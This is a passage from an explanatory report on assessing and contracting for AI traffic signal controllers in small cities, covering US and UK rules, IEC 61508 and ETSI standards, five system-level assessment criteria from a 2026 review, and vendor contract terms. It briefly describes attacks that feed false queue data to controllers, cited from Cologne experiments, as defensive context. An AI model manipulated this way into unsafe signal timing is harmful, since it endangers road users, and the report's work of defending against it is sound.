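The United States and the United Kingdom rely more on general security rules for infrastructure. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) describes a US policy memorandum that lets the agency responsible for each sector set and enforce cybersecurity requirements. In the UK, it describes reforms to existing network security regulations, including a proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, that strengthen oversight and make senior managers more accountable. The paper mentions no US or UK test that an AI signal controller must pass. Both countries' cyber agencies signed the joint guidance, but it isn't binding. A city in either country will probably depend on existing signal rules, such as California's limits on yellow times, and on its contract with the vendor.

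No single standard appears to cover AI, functional safety and signal equipment together. CISA and its partners write that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary computer systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires. They recommend documents from the European standards body ETSI for AI security, including ETSI TS 104 223, which sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems. They take their definition of functional safety from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that must work correctly to keep people safe.

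An operator can use IEC 61508 to make the assurance case for the simple parts that always have to work, such as the conflict monitor and the time limits, and the ETSI baseline for the AI product and the vendor's handling of it. Neither standard replaces a test of what false queues do at a particular junction.

### Assess the model or the whole system

Much AI security research tests a model on its own, with fixed data and a defined attacker. Thapa and colleagues argue in their August 2026 review that such tests aren't enough for critical infrastructure. Operators can't stop the service for testing, often can't inspect the vendor's model, and have to connect it to old equipment. The researchers therefore want operators to judge whether the whole system stays safe and recoverable when the AI is wrong or someone has manipulated it.

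They propose five criteria:

- **Time from detection to containment.** This includes the time staff need to understand an alarm and act on it.
- **Explanations that help an operator decide.** Staff need to know whether to trust the AI, override it or fall back.
- **Robustness to combined attacks.** Tests should mix different methods instead of trying each one separately.
- **Control of the supply chain.** The operator should know where each component came from and be able to return quickly to an earlier version.
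- **Incident response that covers the AI.** Staff should be able to isolate a model, preserve the evidence and keep the service running.

To apply the first criterion, a city has to work out how long an exploit can run before anyone responds, which a detector's accuracy score does not show. If software checks a junction every 15 minutes and staff take ten minutes to confirm an alarm, an exploit can run for 25 minutes. Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces false alarms but raises this to 40 minutes.

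The Cologne results also support looking beyond the model. The same controller performed far worse against an attacker who could rewrite the data from every approach than against one who could only add vehicles on one approach.

Testing the model is still necessary because system limits can hide its weaknesses. The same attack affected the five separately trained Cologne controllers to different degrees, but the 144-second claim would apply equally to all of them. Thapa and colleagues partly agree, writing that records of a component's origin don't prove that it behaves safely, so operators also have to test its behaviour.

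Their review covers language models, AI agents and similar general-purpose systems, not signal controllers. It draws on 226 documents but includes no experiment comparing the two kinds of assessment. The researchers say their criteria are not a complete compliance framework. Their argument is most convincing for deciding whether to switch a controller on, because that decision depends on the whole junction. A model test is more useful for comparing two vendors' products, or two versions of one product, under identical attacks.

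Thapa and colleagues also argue that existing frameworks, including the joint guidance, offer useful principles but little help with old equipment, continuous operation and vendor-controlled models. A small city has all of these problems and may have only one signal engineer. Its best chance to deal with them is before it signs the contract.

### What a small city can ask of a vendor

The joint guidance suggests several contract terms, and a city can adapt them to probing:

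- **An off switch.** The city can disable the AI features without the vendor's help, and the junction keeps working if the internet connection fails.
- **A list of parts.** The vendor explains which functions use AI, where the models run and which software components the product contains.
- **Warnings about bad decisions.** The vendor tells the city if it finds signs that the AI can take inappropriate action. This is broader than a duty to report software flaws, and would cover a trick that uses real cars and breaks into nothing.
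- **No surprise features.** An update can't add or change an AI function until the city agrees.

The last term addresses the unassessed risks that AI features built into other products can bring. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found this problem in interviews at 27 Australian operators in communications, energy and water. The study didn't include transport, but a signal vendor can also add such a feature to an existing product.

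The city should also ask for the assurance case. The vendor can write the general part, including its attack tests and their worst results. The city adds the public inputs, time limits and fallback for each junction. The contract should let an independent tester try to disprove the claims, require the vendor to rerun the attacks after every update, and hold back part of the payment until the system passes the bench tests in the case.

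A town with a dozen signals may have too little buying power to get all this. It can join with its neighbours, since one thorough test of a shared policy serves every town that uses it. If an independent test costs $50,000, ten towns splitting it would pay $5,000 each. Each town would still have to check its own inputs and cabinets, but that takes an engineer and a test bench rather than a research team.

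If no vendor agrees, the town can keep its actuated signals, which may already meet the need. Or it can let the AI adjust each green only slightly and have its own cabinet enforce the limits. With those limits, it can support the 144-second claim without information from the vendor, though it won't know how much delay a false report could cause within them.
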